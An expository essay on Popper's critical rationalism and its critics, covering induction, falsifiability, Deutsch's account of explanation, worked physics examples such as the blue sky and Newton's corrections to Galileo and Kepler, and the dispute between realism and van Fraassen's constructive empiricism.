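# Popper's view that scientific method is about explanations and their flaws, not beliefs, and the objections to it

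## The problem of induction and Popper's answer to it

Karl Popper (1902–1994), a philosopher born in Vienna, held that science grows by guesswork and criticism. Someone proposes a theory, which is only a guess, or *conjecture*, and then looks for what is wrong with it. If they find a flaw, they guess again. Nothing in this procedure shows that a theory is true, or even probable, and Popper thought that nothing needed to. He published this view in German in 1934 and in English, as *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, in 1959. It is called *critical rationalism* because it takes rationality to consist in being open to criticism rather than in justifying theories as true or probable.

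Three later writers matter to the dispute over Popper's view. David Miller, a philosopher at the University of Warwick, describes science in *Machine Guessing I* (2011) as a round of blind variation and selective retention, with reason used at the selection stage. Alan Musgrave, who like Miller was once Popper's research assistant, defends critical rationalism in *Responses* (2006) but says most Popperians think he learned it badly. David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford, restated Popper's account of method in *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory* (2016) to settle whether a disputed version of quantum theory is testable.

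### Hume's argument

Popper's view is a response to an argument which the Scottish philosopher David Hume published in 1739, and again in a shorter form in 1748. Hume asked what supports the step from cases people have observed to cases they have not. Bread of a certain appearance has always nourished those who ate it, and they expect the next loaf to nourish them too. Reasoning of this sort, from observed cases to a further case or to a general law, is *induction*. Musgrave, in *How Popper [Might Have] Solved the Problem of Induction*, an address to a conference for Popper's centenary in 2002, reduces Hume's argument to two premises and a conclusion. Put in terms of laws, it runs:

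1. No set of observed cases, however large, entails a general law.
2. It is reasonable to believe only what one can justify.
3. Therefore it is unreasonable to believe any general law.

This short form of the argument leaves open the possibility that observed cases might justify the law without entailing it. Hume rules this out with a dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs step by step. The inference from past loaves to the next one presupposes that nature is uniform, meaning that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Hume recognised two kinds of reasoning, and he argued that neither can support this presupposition. Demonstrative reasoning, as in geometry, yields only conclusions whose denial is a contradiction, and we can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature will change tomorrow. Probable reasoning draws on experience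 and already assumes that the unobserved will resemble the observed, so using it to defend uniformity is circular. Hume therefore attributed our expectation that nature is uniform to custom or habit.

Scholars dispute whether Hume himself would have asserted (2) and (3). Don Garrett and David Owen read him as making a psychological claim about which mental process produces such expectations, without judging whether the expectations are reasonable. But most readers, including Popper, have taken him to be a sceptic about induction.

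In *The Problem of Induction* (1959), the opening part of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper considers the proposal that a *principle of induction* could put inductive inferences into a logically acceptable form. The principle cannot be a truth of logic, because inductive inferences would then be ordinary deductions and there would be no problem to solve. It must therefore be a substantive universal statement about the world. If we justify it by experience, we need another inductive inference to get from the experience to the principle, and that inference needs a higher-order principle, and so on without end. The alternative is to hold, as Kant did, that the principle is valid independently of experience, but Popper did not think Kant had shown this.

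Hans Reichenbach, a leading defender of induction in the 1930s, wrote that science can never reach truth or falsity, only degrees of probability between them. Popper replied that this does not avoid the problem, because anyone who assigns a probability to a law based on observed cases must appeal to a suitably modified principle of induction, and the regress then starts again.

Popper agreed with Hume up to this point, but they disagreed about whether anybody actually reasons inductively. Hume had no doubt that animals and people form expectations through repetition, and that they could hardly survive otherwise. In a separate essay, also titled *The Problem of Induction* (1953), Popper maintained that neither animals nor people use any such procedure, and that its apparent use is "a kind of optical illusion". He thought they instead try something out and drop it when it fails. The essay supports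 this claim about how minds work by redescribing familiar facts, not by experiment. The logical part of Popper's position does not depend on that claim.

### What an observation can do to a law

Popper's reply to the logical problem begins from a difference between two inferences. Let the law be "All swans are white". The first inference tries to establish it:

- Swan 1 is white, swan 2 is white, and so on up to swan *n*.
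- Therefore all swans are white.

This is invalid, since every premise can be true while the conclusion is false. A single black swan at position *n* + 1 is enough, and making *n* larger does not remove the possibility. The inference would become valid if one added the premise that these *n* swans are all the swans there are, past and future, but looking at swans does not supply that premise. The second inference runs against the law:

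- This swan is not white.
- Therefore not all swans are white.

Here, if the premise is true, the conclusion must be true as well. If *Sx* means "*x* is a swan" and *Wx* means "*x* is white", the law is ∀*x*(*Sx* → *Wx*). No finite list of statements of the form *Sa* ∧ *Wa* entails the law, but a single statement of the form *Sb* ∧ ¬*Wb* entails its negation. Logicians call this kind of deduction *modus tollens*. If the law is true, then this swan is white. It is not white, so the law is false.

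Popper built his account on the asymmetry between verifying and falsifying. Observation reports can contradict a universal law but can never prove one. He saw this as extending Hume, who had considered reasoning from favourable instances but not from counterinstances.

One objection is that observation reports are themselves uncertain, so nobody can conclusively falsify a law either. Popper agreed that the reports are uncertain. The black specimen might not be a swan, and he wrote that in practice we would be most reluctant to accept an isolated counterinstance. But he thought the objection confused what follows from a report with whether to accept it. The asymmetry is exact for what follows from a report, while logic alone cannot settle whether to accept it. This reply is sound, but it makes the asymmetry a fact about statements. A working scientist also needs to know when a theory has failed,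 which is harder to say because a prediction usually rests on several assumptions, any of which may be at fault.

Popper used this asymmetry to explain why Hume's result need not be a problem for science. He took three propositions from a discussion by the physicist Max Born: that a law always goes beyond the observations, that science uses laws everywhere, and that scientists may accept or reject laws only on the basis of observation and experiment. These seem inconsistent, and Born gave up the third. Popper kept all three, arguing that they conflict only if accepting a law means regarding it as established. If acceptance is tentative, scientists can accept or reject a theory according to whether experiments have eliminated it, and they never have to infer it from the results. His favourite example was Newton's mechanics. No theory had been more successful, so if repeated success could establish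 a theory, it would have established Newton's. Yet Einstein's theory replaced it in astronomy, and quantum theory replaced it for atoms.

### Falsifiability and corroboration

The asymmetry is useful only for theories that some observation could contradict, and Popper defined this property exactly. A *basic statement* reports a particular observable event at a particular place and time, such as "there is a black swan on this lake now". The class of all possible basic statements includes false ones and ones that conflict with each other. In Popper's *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), a theory is *falsifiable* if it divides this class unambiguously into two non-empty parts: the basic statements it contradicts, called its *potential falsifiers*, and those it permits. The statement about the black swan is a potential falsifier of "All swans are white". The theory permits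 "there is a white swan on this lake now" but does not imply it, since the theory would hold even if the lake were empty.

A law, then, in effect rules certain things out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example of the law of the conservation of energy, which amounts to the claim that there are no perpetual motion machines. A theory that rules out more is more informative about the world and can be wrong in more ways, and Popper counted both as merits.

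A true theory can be falsifiable, because falsifiability depends on what the theory rules out, not on what has happened. Popper meant falsifiability to distinguish the theories of empirical science from everything else, including metaphysics and myth, some of which he valued and some of which had later grown into science. Members of the Vienna Circle, the philosophers who tied meaning to verification, mistook it for a test of whether a statement has meaning.

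Popper calls a theory *corroborated* if it has so far survived severe tests and has not been replaced by a better one. The tests must be real attempts to refute the theory, so easily obtained agreement with the evidence does not count. A corroborated theory has "proved its mettle", but the next test may still refute it. Popper insisted that corroboration does not make a theory true or probable, because treating past success as raising the probability of future success would be induction. Some critics suspect that corroboration relies on induction anyway. There are always many unrefuted hypotheses, some of which conflict with each other, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on induction suggests that Popper arguably moved away from a strictly deductive view of science when he ranked such hypotheses by corroboration.

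### Einstein and Adler

Popper traced these ideas to Vienna in 1919, when he was a student. He told the story in a 1953 Cambridge lecture, published as *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* (1957). He was doing social work in children's clinics run by Alfred Adler, a psychologist who explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. Popper once told Adler about a case that did not seem to him to fit the theory. Adler analysed it easily, though he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience", and Popper replied that with this new case it had presumably become thousand-and-one-fold. Popper suspected that Adler had also interpreted each earlier case in the light of the theory and then counted it as support.

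To show how weak such support is, Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. On Adler's theory, both men suffer from feelings of inferiority. The first needs to prove that he dares commit a crime, and the second that he dares attempt the rescue. Freud's psychoanalysis explains the first man by repression and the second by sublimation. Popper found that either theory could explain any human behaviour he could think of. He came to think this was their weakness, though their admirers saw it as a strength, because a theory that fits whatever anyone does has no potential falsifiers.

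Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that the sun attracts light, so a star whose light passes close to the sun should appear slightly displaced away from it. The sun's glare ordinarily hides such stars, but astronomers can photograph them during a total eclipse, photograph the same stars at night, and compare the distances between them on the two plates. Arthur Eddington's expedition did this in 1919 and found the effect. Popper was impressed that the expedition might have found no displacement, which on his account would have refuted Einstein's theory. He admitted in a footnote that he was simplifying, because about half of the displacement also follows from classical physics if light consists of projectiles. The measurement therefore had to distinguish the full displacement from half of it, which made the prediction riskier than the simple version suggests.

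Popper may have been unfair to the psychologists. Adolf Grünbaum later argued, with examples, that Freud's theories do have testable consequences. If Grünbaum is right, Popper picked a poor example of an unfalsifiable theory, but this doesn't affect his definition of falsifiability.

Popper also recalled that few in his circle would have said they *believed* Einstein's theory. It stood out to them because it risked being refuted, and they could see that without deciding whether it was true.

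### Problems come before observations

Popper denied that science could begin with observations and move from them to theories, as it presumably would if it were inductive. He once opened a lecture in Vienna by telling physics students to take pencil and paper, observe carefully, and write down what they had observed. They asked what he wanted them to observe. One could record endlessly many things in a lecture room, and only a question or an interest makes some of them worth recording. So on Popper's account a scientist starts from a problem, proposes a theory to solve it, and makes the observations that would show whether the theory fails to solve it.

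NPTEL's course text *Science as Culture Social Context of the Production of Scientific Knowledge* gives a good reason to think that problems do not come from observation alone: two people can observe much the same thing and only one of them find a problem in it, because only that person expected something else. That expectation came before the observation and was already a rudimentary theory. This does not tell us where the first expectation came from, but it removes the supposed starting point of induction, a stock of observations gathered with no theory in mind.

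### Method without belief, and two complaints

Deutsch carried this line of thought further in 2016, and the statement that scientific methodology is "not about anyone's beliefs or disbeliefs" is his, not Popper's. He says that his account closely follows Popper's and differs, if at all, by treating fundamental science as exclusively explanatory. In a footnote he adds that he is not claiming that Popper's philosophy entails the account, or that the account departs from it significantly. He accepts that Popper would not have welcomed this use of his ideas, because Popper rejected the quantum theory in question, at least in the versions known at the time. Their wording does differ in substance. Popper wrote of accepting theories tentatively, and was willing to describe competing hypotheses as beliefs, some of which survive criticism. Deutsch holds that nobody ever accepts a theory in any sense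 beyond having conjectured it. He also denies that passing a test gives a theory any support, whereas Popper allowed that it can do so for the time being.

Critics have made two main complaints about this view. The first is that it leaves out half of science, perhaps the more remarkable half, because it doesn't explain how people come up with theories. Popper held that inventing a theory neither needs logical analysis nor is open to it, and he left the question to psychology. Deutsch's method assumes that someone has already conjectured the theories, and includes no instructions for conjecturing them.

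The second complaint is about rational belief. If nothing ever justifies a theory, nobody seems to have better reason to believe it, or to rely on it in practice, than to believe or rely on its negation. Volker Gadenne, whom Musgrave quotes with approval, says that a critical rationalism that rejects every kind of justification is simply scepticism. Musgrave answers the complaint by denying premise (2) of Hume's argument, while other Popperians reply that their method never needed a theory of reasonable belief.

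## What a scientific explanation is, and how it accounts for appearances

Popper and Deutsch both say that science tries to find explanations, and that it neither proves its theories nor shows that they are probable. They define an explanation slightly differently.

### Two definitions

For Deutsch, a scientific explanation is a statement of what exists in reality, how it behaves, and how that accounts for the *explicandum*, the thing to be explained (plural *explicanda*; many philosophers write *explanandum*). A scientific theory is a conjectured explanation that observation and experiment can test. "Gravity is not due to the curvature of spacetime" contradicts Einstein's explanation of gravity, but it isn't an explanation itself because it doesn't say what gravity is due to. A rule for calculating the dates of future eclipses from the dates of past ones would not be an explanation either,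 however accurate, because it leaves out the sun and the moon. Deutsch holds that a theory consists of an explanation, though it must also imply predictions.

The things science tries to explain, its explicanda, usually involve appearances, such as the colour of the sky. But they can also be theoretical facts, which nobody observes directly. Deutsch's example is that gravity and the force between electric charges, in their classical forms, are both inversely proportional to the square of the distance. One can reasonably ask why two different forces share this law, and part of the answer may be geometrical. An influence that spreads evenly and without loss through three-dimensional space passes through spheres of area 4π*r*², so its strength per unit area falls as the square of the distance grows.

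Popper (1996), in *Realism and the Aim of Science*, a book that includes his 1957 essay "The Aim of Science", treats an explanation as a set of statements. One of them describes the explicandum. The others, which do the explaining, he called the *explicans*. He thought that science aims at satisfactory explanations, and that a satisfactory explicans meets these conditions:

1. It logically entails the explicandum.
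2. It ought to be true. Usually nobody will know that it is, but nobody may know it to be false, even after the most critical examination.
3. It is independently testable, which means that it has testable consequences other than the explicandum.
4. It consists of universal laws that could be falsified, together with *initial conditions*, which are statements about the particular circumstances.

The third condition excludes circular explanations. Popper imagines someone who says that the sea is rough today because Neptune is angry. Asked how they know that Neptune is angry, they point to the rough sea, so the only evidence for the explicans is the explicandum itself. O'Hear notes that the fourth condition is meant to prevent a trivial way of meeting the third. An example is the explicans "The sea is rough today, these plums are juicy, and all ravens are black". It entails that the sea is rough,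 and one can test it independently by eating a plum, but plums have nothing to do with the sea. A universal law connects the explicandum with other events of the same kind at other places and times, so the independent tests apply to the part of the explicans that explains it.

Popper wrote that a scientific explanation, when it is a discovery, explains "the known by the unknown". We usually know the explicandum (the thing to be explained) already, or assume that we do, because there is little point in explaining something that may never have happened. We have to find the explicans (the thing that explains it). This reverses a common idea of explanation as reducing something strange to something familiar. Requiring the explicandum to be known also helps to identify what needs explaining. If people report flying saucers, the explicandum may be the reports rather than the saucers.

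Popper's conditions are more exact than Deutsch's definition, but they admit deductions that aren't explanations. The standard counterexample is usually credited to the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger. A flagpole casts a shadow ten metres long when the sun stands at 45 degrees. From the length of the shadow, the angle of the sun and the law that light travels in straight lines, one can deduce that the pole is ten metres high. This deduction meets Popper's conditions, since the law is universal and well tested and one can check the initial conditions independently. Yet the pole's height explains the shadow's length, not the reverse. Deutsch's definition excludes the deduction because it requires an explanation to describe how what exists brings the explicandum about, and shadows do not bring about poles. However, he leaves "accounts for" undefined, and says that his argument needs only some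 marks of bad explanations, not precise criteria for good ones.

Neither author thinks that explanation comes to an end. Popper illustrates this with a clock. The arrangement of its wheels explains the regular motion of its hands, but only if we assume that the wheels are rigid and cannot pass through one another. A lattice of atoms can explain the rigidity, but this assumes laws of attraction and repulsion between the atoms. Each explanation relies on some structure and some laws, which can themselves be explained. Popper therefore rejected *essentialism*, his name for the view that science should look for ultimate explanations, which describe the essence of a thing and leave nothing more to ask. Some of Newton's followers took gravity to be an essential property of matter, but Newton disagreed and said that he had not yet found its cause. If everyone had agreed with the followers, nobody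 would have had a reason to look for the explanation that Einstein later found.

### Why the sky is blue

Deutsch's example of an appearance is the perceived blueness of the sky, which he attributes to photons of different energies scattering differently. The usual short version of this explanation is incomplete.

Sunlight is a mixture of all the visible colours. If we look at a part of the sky away from the sun, the light that reaches us must have changed direction on the way, since light travelling straight from the sun would have missed our eyes. On a clear day air molecules do most of the redirecting. They are more than a thousand times smaller than the wavelength of visible light. The electric field of the light makes the charges in a molecule oscillate, and the oscillating charges give off light of the same frequency in many directions. The field they give off is proportional to their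 acceleration, and so, for oscillations of a given size, to the square of the frequency. Intensity is proportional to the square of the field, and therefore to the fourth power of the frequency. In terms of the wavelength λ, this means:

scattered intensity ∝ 1/λ⁴

Blue light has a wavelength of about 450 nanometres and red light about 650. Since (650/450)⁴ is about 4.4, molecules scatter blue light about 4.4 times as strongly as red.

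Many popular accounts stop at this point, but the same law implies that the sky should be violet. Violet light at 400 nanometres scatters about 7 times as strongly as red light and 1.6 times as strongly as blue. To explain how the scattered light looks, we also need to know that sunlight contains less violet than blue and that the human eye is less sensitive to violet. The eye responds to a mixture of wavelengths through three kinds of colour receptor, rather than by picking out the strongest wavelength. Their combined response to the light of the sky is nearly the same as their response to blue light mixed with white.

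So the explanation of how the sky looks includes a theory of the person looking. Popper makes a related point about colour. We see red as more like orange than like green, and he attributes this to a physiological mechanism in us that has a red–green component and a yellow–blue one. The likeness is real, but nobody concludes from it that red things have a greater physical affinity with orange things.

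Someone admiring the blue sky does not see the molecules, oscillating charges or receptors in their own eyes that explain its colour. This illustrates Deutsch's point that explanations typically account for appearances by an unperceived reality that brings them about, "though not only them". The last phrase amounts to Popper's independent testability. If molecules scatter more blue light than red out of a beam, a beam that has crossed a lot of air should have lost most of its blue, and the setting sun is indeed red. Light scattered at right angles to the sun's direction should also be strongly polarised, which one can check by turning a polarising filter. The conjecture that air is simply a blue substance, like tinted glass, accounts for the blue sky equally well, but it implies that the setting sun, seen through more air, should look bluer than the sun at noon.

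### How a theory can correct what it explains

Popper's first condition was that the explanation (the explicans) entails what it explains (the explicandum). His own favourite example fails this condition, because Newton's theory explains Galileo's law of falling bodies and Kepler's laws of planetary motion but, strictly speaking, contradicts both.

Galileo held that a falling body has a constant acceleration, air resistance aside. According to Newton, the acceleration depends on the distance from the centre of the Earth. If *M* is the Earth's mass, *R* its radius and *G* the gravitational constant, the acceleration at height *h* is

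*g*(*h*) = *GM*/(*R* + *h*)² ≈ *g*(0) × (1 − 2*h*/*R*)

where the approximation holds for heights much smaller than *R*. The radius is about 6,370 kilometres, so the acceleration decreases by about 0.03% for every kilometre of height. At the top of a tower of a hundred metres the difference is 0.003%, far too small for Galileo to have noticed. At 400 kilometres it is 11%. A falling body therefore speeds up at a growing rate, and Galileo's constant is not a constant. Similarly, Galileo thought that a thrown stone follows a parabola, whereas on Newton's theory it follows part of an ellipse. One can recover Galileo's results exactly only by adding the false assumption that the Earth's radius is infinite.

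The case of Kepler is similar. His third law relates a planet's mean distance from the sun, *a*, to the time *T* it takes to go round, and makes *a*³/*T*² the same for every planet. For two bodies with masses *m*₀ and *m*₁, Newton's theory yields, in suitable units,

*a*³/*T*² = *m*₀ + *m*₁

If *m*₀ is the mass of the sun, this is the same for every planet only if all the planets have equal masses or no mass. Kepler's law is a good approximation because the planets are so light compared with the sun. Jupiter, the heaviest, has about a thousandth of the sun's mass, so its orbit of nearly twelve years takes about two days less than a very light planet's would at the same distance.

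Newton's theory does not entail the older laws. It entails something close to them, and implies where they go wrong and by how much. Popper accepted this and described the result as better than the deduction originally asked for. This weakens his first condition considerably, because the new theory now has to entail only that the old law would have seemed true given the measurements people had made. Deutsch's wording, on which an explanation "accounts for" its explicandum, already allows for this.

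Popper also saw that an explanation of this kind cannot be circular in the way that Neptune's anger is, because it contradicts what it explains instead of repeating it. The corrections provide further tests. He considered such a correction a sufficient but not a necessary sign that the new theory is deeper than the old one. He thought Maxwell's theory of light went deeper than Fresnel's earlier wave theory without correcting it in this sense.

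Popper also concluded that nobody can have derived Newton's theory from Galileo's and Kepler's laws, by deduction or by induction, because no valid argument leads from consistent premises to a conclusion that contradicts them. Newton, however, regarded those laws as partial premises for his theory. Nor can the older laws make the new theory probable, since a statement inconsistent with the evidence has probability zero given that evidence. Popper said in 1980 that he knew of no serious answer to this argument. An inductivist can answer that the premises were the measurements, each with a margin of error, rather than the exact laws, and that Newton's theory is consistent with those measurements. Popper's argument works against anybody who thinks that Newton generalised from the exact laws, but refuting an inductivist who starts from the measurements requires Hume's argument again.

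### How observation enters

On this view, observations supply many of the things to be explained, and we use them to test explanations. But observations already involve theory. *The Beginning of Infinity* (Deutsch, 2011) uses the stars as an example. At night we see small, cold-looking dots. We know that they are the white-hot surfaces of distant nuclear furnaces, but we can't see this, because eyes detect only the light that is inside them at the time. Everything we know about where that light came from, and how long ago, comes from theory.

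Popper thought that every report of an observation, however modest, involves theory. "Here is a glass of water" goes beyond any experience, because "glass" and "water" stand for things that behave in lawlike ways. If the liquid turned out not to freeze at any temperature, we would stop calling it water. Philosophers call observation *theory-laden* for this reason. "I see that this table is white" is no safer a starting point than "This table is white". It is about the speaker rather than the table, and Popper thought it was harder for other people to test.

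Popper's account of refutation depends on basic statements about particular observable events. A basic statement has the form "There is a so-and-so at such-and-such a place and time". Different observers must be able to test it, and each test leads to further basic statements that they could test in turn. If every statement needed testing before anyone could use it, no test would ever finish. The German philosopher Jakob Fries had described three apparent choices, which were to accept some statements dogmatically, justify statements by other statements without end, or rest them on perceptual experience. Popper took something from each, but gave up the demand for justification that had made them look like failures. In his account, investigators stop at a statement that is easy to test and on which they agree. Stopping there is a sort of dogma, but a harmless one, because anyone who doubts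 the statement can resume the tests.

Popper held that investigators accept a basic statement by decision. Perceptual experience may cause or motivate that decision, but the statement cannot be justified by the experience, "no more than by thumping the table" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), because only another statement can stand in a logical relation to it.

He compared the decision to a jury's verdict. A jury answers a question of fact set by the law, under rules designed to find the truth, and the court then applies the law to the verdict. The verdict may be false, so the rules allow a higher court to quash it. For Popper, investigators likewise answer a question raised by a theory, and what they accept is open to revision. He also compared science to a building on piles driven into a swamp. The builders stop when the piles are firm enough to carry the structure for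 the time being, not because they have reached solid ground.

Popper's investigators decide only which singular statements to accept. Whether a theory conflicts with those statements is then a matter of logic. A conventionalist, in the sense Popper opposed, decides to keep a universal theory, perhaps because it is simple, and interprets observations to fit it. Popper thought that Otto Neurath, a member of the Vienna Circle, was right to let scientists delete an observation report that contradicted their system, but wrong to give no rules for doing so, because without rules they could save any system.

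### Whether this cuts science off from the senses

In *John Watkins on the empirical basis and the corroboration of scientific theories*, Zahar counts the status of basic statements among the most serious difficulties for Popper's philosophy of science. Suppose a theory implies that a pointer will stay at rest, but the observers agree that it moved. If seeing it move gives them no reason to think it moved, their agreement looks no better than an agreement that it stayed at rest. *Karl Popper's Theory of the Empirical Basis*, a dissertation on this problem, reports that critics have concluded we would have no reason to prefer an unrefuted theory to a "refuted" one. Popper's asymmetry would then not help anyone choose between theories.

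The jury comparison does not remove the worry. Most of us think that testimony and exhibits give jurors reasons for their verdict. A jury that followed every rule of procedure but slept through the evidence would have done its job badly, and it is hard to say why if evidence can only cause a verdict and not give a reason for it.

Popper also can't say that experience justifies basic statements, because that would presuppose inductive inference, according to the same dissertation. A statement about a glass of water has consequences for how it will behave tomorrow, and present experience doesn't include those. A critic can therefore argue that Popper must either accept basic statements by arbitrary decision or rely on the induction he rejected.

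One Popperian reply starts from biology. Shearmur's *Popper's Theory of Basic Statements* traces that theory to Popper's early biological approach to psychology. Popper said that, psychologically, accepting a basic statement may be a purposeful and well-adapted reaction. On this account, sense organs help an animal cope with its surroundings, and the reactions they produce are not random, even though they prove nothing. That explains why observers agree as often as they do, and why their agreement differs from an agreement to say the opposite of what they saw. But this account is itself a scientific theory that people tested by using their senses, so it doesn't justify trusting them. Popper would presumably reply that he never claimed to provide such a justification.

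Musgrave (2009), in *Experience and perceptual belief*, gives a different reply, based on the fact that "belief" can mean either the act of believing something or the content believed. He argues that seeing the pointer move is a reason, as well as a cause, for the act of believing that it moved. It is not a reason for the content, since it does not show that the pointer moved or even that it probably did. Popper's critics assume that a reason for believing something must be a reason for the thing believed. Musgrave calls this assumption *justificationism* and rejects it. Without this assumption, the observers can reasonably believe what they see and reject the theory that contradicts it, and they make no inductive inference in doing so.

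This answers the objection more directly than Popper's talk of decisions. But it also needs a principle that Popper's logic does not supply, roughly that it is reasonable to believe what one seems to perceive until one finds a reason not to. Musgrave accepts a general principle of this sort, that if people have seriously tried to show that a view is false and failed, their failure is a reason to think it true for the time being. A critic who thinks that reasons for believing have to bear on truth will reply that Musgrave has only renamed the problem, and the dispute is then about reasonable belief in general.

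Deutsch's account suggests another way to look at the case, though he does not present it as an answer to these critics. If the observers report that the pointer moved, their reports are explicanda whether or not it moved. One explanation is that it did. Others are that a lorry shook the bench or that someone misread the scale. Each is a conjecture that one can criticise like any other. One can ask what explains the reports without first accepting them as true, just as one can ask what explains reports of flying saucers without believing in flying saucers. Sensory reports are therefore part of what a theory has to account for. They have no authority, but a theorist cannot ignore them at will, because deleting a report does not explain it.

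### The case for stopping at the observable

If all tests concern observable events, why should science go beyond them? *Instrumentalism* is the view that it shouldn't. On this view, a theory is a tool for predicting observations, and talk of forces or electrons is part of the tool and describes nothing. The view has a long history. Deutsch, in an article for *Times Higher Education*, recalls that in 1633 the Inquisition forced Galileo to renounce the claim that the earth really moves, but did not object to the claim that Copernicus's system was a useful and accurate model.

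George Berkeley, the eighteenth-century philosopher, argued that nobody observes a force of attraction. We observe bodies moving, he thought, and the word "force" helps us calculate how they move. Later events seem to support him. When Einstein's theory replaced Newton's, physicists gave up the idea of a force acting across empty space but went on using Newton's formulas to predict the motions of planets. An instrumentalist can say that the success of Newton's theory had depended on the formulas, not on the force.

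In 1980 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave this line of thought a stronger form in *The Scientific Image*. He dropped the claim that theories do not describe anything, and held that a theory of electrons is literally about electrons and is either true or false. His view, *constructive empiricism*, is that science aims at theories that are *empirically adequate*, whether or not they are true, and that to accept a theory is to believe only that it is empirically adequate. A theory is empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable things and events is true, including those in the past and future that nobody will ever observe. "Observable" here means observable by human beings without instruments, if they are in the right place. The moons of Jupiter are observable because an astronaut could go and look at them, but electrons are not.

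The argument for stopping there is simple. Let *T* be a theory and *E*(*T*) the claim that *T* is empirically adequate. *T* entails *E*(*T*), but *E*(*T*) does not entail *T*. So whatever probabilities one assigns,

*P*(*T*) ≤ *P*(*E*(*T*))

Someone who believes *T* risks being wrong about electrons as well as about what we can observe. No observation can expose an error about electrons alone, because any observation that conflicts with *T* also conflicts with *E*(*T*).

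This is a particular problem for Popper, who cannot object to the inequality because he himself insisted that bolder theories are less probable. He would normally prefer the bolder theory because it rules out more. But he measured how much a theory rules out by its potential falsifiers, and *T* and *E*(*T*) have the same ones. Falsifiability therefore gives no reason to prefer the claim that there are electrons to the claim that everything observable is as if there were.

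Realists often reply that it would be a miracle if a theory predicted so well without being at least nearly true. Van Fraassen answered that we should not be surprised to find successful theories in use, because scientists have discarded the unsuccessful ones. This is close to Popper's picture, in which theories compete and scientists reject those that fail their tests.

### What the realists reply

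Popper's main argument against instrumentalism is about testing. Engineers may test an airframe until it breaks, but they do not then reject all airframes of that type, because they were testing how much it would bear so that they could use the type within its limits. A navigator can likewise go on using Newton's theory as an instrument within its range of application, although the theory is false. But physicists who tested Newton's theory against Einstein's wanted to know whether it was true. An instrumentalist can say only that they discovered its range was smaller than people had thought. The argument assumes that scientists care about truth, as many of them seem to. It does not count against van Fraassen's view, however, since an empirically inadequate theory is false and experiments can refute it.

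In *Realism and the Aim of Science* Popper adds an argument from what physics implies about unobserved things. Reichenbach had held that when nobody is looking at a tree, it is a matter of convenience whether we say it remains one tree or splits into two that cast a single shadow. Popper objected that splitting a tree and putting it back together would take enormous forces, and there is no sign of them. Physics therefore implies that the tree does not split, and a philosopher who calls this a choice of language is correcting physics. Popper's argument assumes that we should take the laws of physics to apply to unobserved things just as they do to observed ones. It is a good reply to Reichenbach but not to van Fraassen, who already agrees that the tree does not split, since a tree is observable even when nobody observes it. For electrons, van Fraassen grants what the theory implies but withholds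 belief.

Popper also had a version of the argument from miracles. Sankey (2006), in *Why Is It Rational to Believe Scientific Theories Are True?*, cites a 1974 footnote in which Popper says that if there were no truth in Einstein's theory, its correct prediction of very precise measurements that earlier theories had not predicted would be a highly improbable coincidence. Popper admitted that only a realist can use this argument, because it assumes that the world is more like what modern theories describe than what superseded ones describe. He conceded that there may be a "whiff of inductivism" in that. The argument adds rather little, because a constructive empiricist will not grant the assumption.

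Perhaps for this reason, Popper did not make his method depend on realism. He thought the search for satisfactory explanations is hard to understand unless there is something to discover. But he also wrote that once we know that the aim is to explain and that the best explanations are the most severely tested, we know all we need to know as methodologists. Realism gives some encouragement but does not guarantee that anyone will reach the aim.

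Musgrave defends realism more directly. As Sankey describes his position, science aims at truth, and the world it tries to explain is the same world of tables and trees that common sense accepts. Musgrave restricts the argument from success to theories that correctly predict facts nobody used in constructing them. This improves the argument, because van Fraassen's answer that unsuccessful theories are discarded is weakest for such predictions. Selection explains why current theories fit the facts scientists selected them for, but not why one of them should go on to fit a quite different kind of fact. Musgrave still has to assume that such a success calls for an explanation, and that it is reasonable to believe the best one available. The second assumption is a claim about belief that many of Popper's followers reject.

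Musgrave also argued, in 1985, that van Fraassen could not consistently draw his line between the observable and the unobservable. To apply constructive empiricism, you have to believe that electrons are unobservable. But "electrons are unobservable" is not a statement about observable things, so a constructive empiricist who accepts a theory implying it is not entitled to believe it. Van Fraassen replied that if electrons existed and were observable, the theory would be wrong about something observable. Someone who believes the theory is empirically adequate can therefore believe that electrons are unobservable if they exist, which he thought was enough. It probably is enough to draw the line, but it does not explain why belief should stop at what is observable.

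One could try to avoid the whole dispute by redefining truth. Hilary Putnam proposed at one time that a true statement is one that it would be rational to accept under ideal conditions, and Brian Ellis held that truth is what it is right to believe. There would then be no gap between a theory that meets every standard of inquiry and a true one. Musgrave's objection, which Sankey sets out, takes only two steps:

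- Necessarily, "Electrons exist" is true if and only if it is right to believe that electrons exist.
- "Electrons exist" is true if and only if electrons exist.

It follows that, necessarily, electrons exist if and only if it is right to believe that they do. This would tie the existence of electrons to standards of belief, although electrons presumably existed before there was anybody to believe anything. The argument assumes, as most philosophers accept, that the second step holds by the meaning of "true". It leaves the realist with the gap, but shows the problem with closing it by definition.

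Deutsch replies, in his article on Galileo, that treating passing experimental tests as the purpose of a theory is like thinking that the purpose of an aeroplane is to pass airworthiness tests. A doctor may be able to recognise a disease, predict its course and, with luck, cure it with a drug that nobody understands, but finding a way to eliminate the disease requires knowing how it works. He also thinks that "as if" theories are too easy to produce. For example, the claim that dinosaurs never lived and that their fossils came into being with the rest of the Earth in 4004 BC agrees with every observation palaeontologists have made.

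In 2016 Deutsch added that no prediction can be strictly explanationless. An experiment can test something only if someone explains which other factors could have affected the result and which could not. That explanation usually goes beyond what anyone observes. For example, an experimenter who measures the colour of the sky with a spectrometer relies on a theory of what happens inside the spectrometer.

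These arguments show that scientists need explanations that mention unobservable things, but not that the explanations have to be true. Van Fraassen also thought that scientists should look for explanations, because this is a good way to find empirically adequate theories, and he could say that the doctor needs a theory of the disease that works rather than one that is true. Nor does he need to suppose that the fossils were created in 4004 BC, since dinosaurs are observable and he can believe in them. Deutsch assumes that we want to understand what the world is like, and that a theory that got only its observable consequences right would not give us that understanding.

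If one grants Deutsch this aim, the inequality matters much less. It bears on whether *T* or *E*(*T*) is safer to believe, and Deutsch is not looking for safe beliefs. He expects even our best theories to be false. The claim that everything observable is as if there were electrons may well be less risky than the theory of electrons, but its only explanation of the observations comes from that theory.

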